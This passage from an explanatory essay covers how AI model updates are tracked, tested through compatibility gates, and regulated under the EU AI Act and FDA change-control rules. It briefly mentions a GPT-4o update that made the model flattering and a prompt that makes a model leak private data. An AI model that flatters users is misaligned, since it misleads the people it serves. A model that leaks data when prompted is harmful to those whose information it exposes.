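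Replicate, a company that hosts models, already labels each deployment with a hash of its contents and keeps old deployments available. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that fixed identifiers are feasible. It is good evidence, but without attestation customers still have to trust Replicate to run what the label describes.

### Taking one update through a gate

An exact identifier changes even when an update makes no practical difference, so a deployer must still check whether the new version suits its application. In April 2026, Chishti and colleagues proposed a production contract that sets the limits for this check. In a step called a compatibility gate, the deployer groups its tests by risk, runs each test several times and compares the results with those limits before adopting an update.

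Suppose a company's coding assistant uses the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which shuts down in January 2027. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. The company gives both models 1,000 database tasks, 500 requests for data in JSON and 200 security checks. The limits for the first, third and fourth rows below are examples from Chishti and colleagues. The negative-flip limit and all the results are invented.

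| Check | Limit | GPT-4o | GPT-6 Luna | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database code that passes its tests | More than 95% | 960 of 1,000 | 962 of 1,000 | Pass |
| Negative flips on database tasks | At most 2% of the old version's successes | 8 of 960 when compared with itself | 24 of 960 (2.5%) | Fail |
| Correctly formatted JSON | 100% | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 | Pass |
| Security violations | None | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | Pass |

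The update would have passed a gate with only a pass threshold, since the overall score rose slightly, but it fails the negative-flip limit. The null test produced only 8 flips, so chance is unlikely to explain all 24 of the update's flips.

Engineers then read the 24 failures and find that 15 involve dates in an unusual format. They add an instruction about dates and run the tests again. Negative flips fall to 11, or 1.1 per cent, and GPT-6 Luna passes. Because the engineers wrote the instruction after reading these failures, they should also test it on tasks they have not seen. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on both a permanent set of requests and a new set that reflects changed conditions.

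The security tests found no violations in 200 checks, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1.5 per cent. Meeting the limit of zero therefore does not show that the true rate is zero.

Gates work best when the deployer controls the date of adoption. If a provider moves an alias or changes a safety filter, customers may encounter the new behaviour before the gate runs, and the deployer can only switch to a fallback. A gate can delay a migration only until the provider shuts down the old model. Deployers also have to maintain the tests, and the tools for running them can be discontinued. OpenAI, for example, is closing its evaluation platform on 30 November 2026 and directing customers to another product, Promptfoo.

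### When a change has legal consequences

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit, undergoes a "substantial modification". The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. Because the definition excludes changes that the provider planned for at the start, it is narrower than Ciaperoni and colleagues suggest. They write that the Act requires a new assessment for any change that alters a system's risk profile.

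A change can therefore matter a lot to users without being a substantial modification. These rules would not normally apply if a general chatbot became colder, but they might apply if an update made a recruitment tool much less accurate, because accuracy is one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Claude to "draw up and keep up-to-date the technical documentation of the model". They must provide it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, and must give separate information to companies that build products on the model. Free and open-source models are exempt from these duties unless they pose systemic risk. The Act does not require developers to publish either set of documents, so regulators may be able to obtain records that the audits of public documents could not find.

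Abraham and Bucknall criticise European rules and guidance for relying on words such as "material" and "substantial" without saying how much behaviour has to change. The European Commission's guidelines include a threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning. Rewriting a system prompt could transform a chatbot's behaviour without approaching such a threshold, because it requires no training.

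One proposal would tie three duties to three observable events. A large change in capabilities or refusals, or a new dangerous capability, would require a full re-evaluation. Drift beyond a set threshold on a large collection of prompts would require updated documents. A change to a component such as a system prompt, filter or router would require a log entry within a fixed time. The proposal does not set the thresholds, and someone would still have to decide which behaviours to test.

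The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve specified changes to medical devices in advance. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the maker of an approved device does not need a supplemental application for a change "consistent with a predetermined change control plan" that the agency has approved. A similar rule covers devices that reach the market through the FDA's clearance process. These rules apply to AI software that counts as a medical device, but not to general chatbots. In its guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

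For example, a company that sells software for reading heart traces might plan to retrain it every year on data from new hospitals. The plan could require each new version to detect at least 92 per cent of dangerous rhythms in a fixed set of recordings. A version that met this requirement and the plan's other conditions could go into use without another application. Extending the software to diagnose a different disease would fall outside the plan.

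Such a plan works much like a compatibility gate, except that the FDA reviews the tests and limits before the company uses them. The EU has a comparable exception in Article 43(4), under which changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in its first assessment. Both arrangements suit a product with a narrow purpose and a clear measure of success. A general chatbot has thousands of uses, so its provider could not list in advance every behaviour that an update might affect.

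### Arguments against full disclosure

The strongest reason for changing a system without notice is security. If someone finds a prompt that makes a model reveal private data, the provider should close the hole immediately, and describing it first would help attackers. A promise never to change behaviour would therefore be dangerous, and OpenAI's retirement policy makes an exception for safety for a similar reason. Urgency justifies delaying the details, but the change should still be recorded. A provider could log the date it altered a safety component and explain the fault once the repair is complete, as software companies often do.

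Cost is a better argument against keeping every old model running than against keeping records. Old models occupy hardware that newer ones could use. OpenAI tells developers that in some cases they may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, so continued access depends partly on price. Repeating a full safety evaluation after every small update would also be expensive, so Abraham and Bucknall reserve it for large changes. They expect providers to resist even this because of compliance costs, exposure to audits and lost flexibility. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already operate under formal rules for disclosing changes.

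Trade secrets limit what a provider can reasonably publish, since detailed accounts of training data or routing could help competitors, but a hash reveals neither. Ristea and Mavroudis also point to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let a provider prove it used a particular model without revealing the model, though researchers are still developing this for AI. Some disclosure is already commercially possible, since Together AI publishes the numerical precision of the models it hosts, although the six other hosts in Abraham and Bucknall's sample do not.

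Outside testing could reduce the need for disclosure, but six of the nine developers have terms that ban benchmarking or restrict competing uses broadly enough to discourage testing. When a company forbids testing and also withholds its records, customers can rely only on what it tells them. Cohere explicitly forbids benchmarking, although it had the highest percentage score for transparency. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest, which would still let companies act against competitors who copy their models.

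Finally, providers make too many small changes to describe each one. OpenAI does not log every minor adjustment to ChatGPT, and few users would read a complete list. Software could read it for them, but only two of the nine developers publish a changelog that programs can process. Providers also cannot always tell in advance which changes are important enough to report, as with OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update and Anthropic's instruction to write shorter answers.
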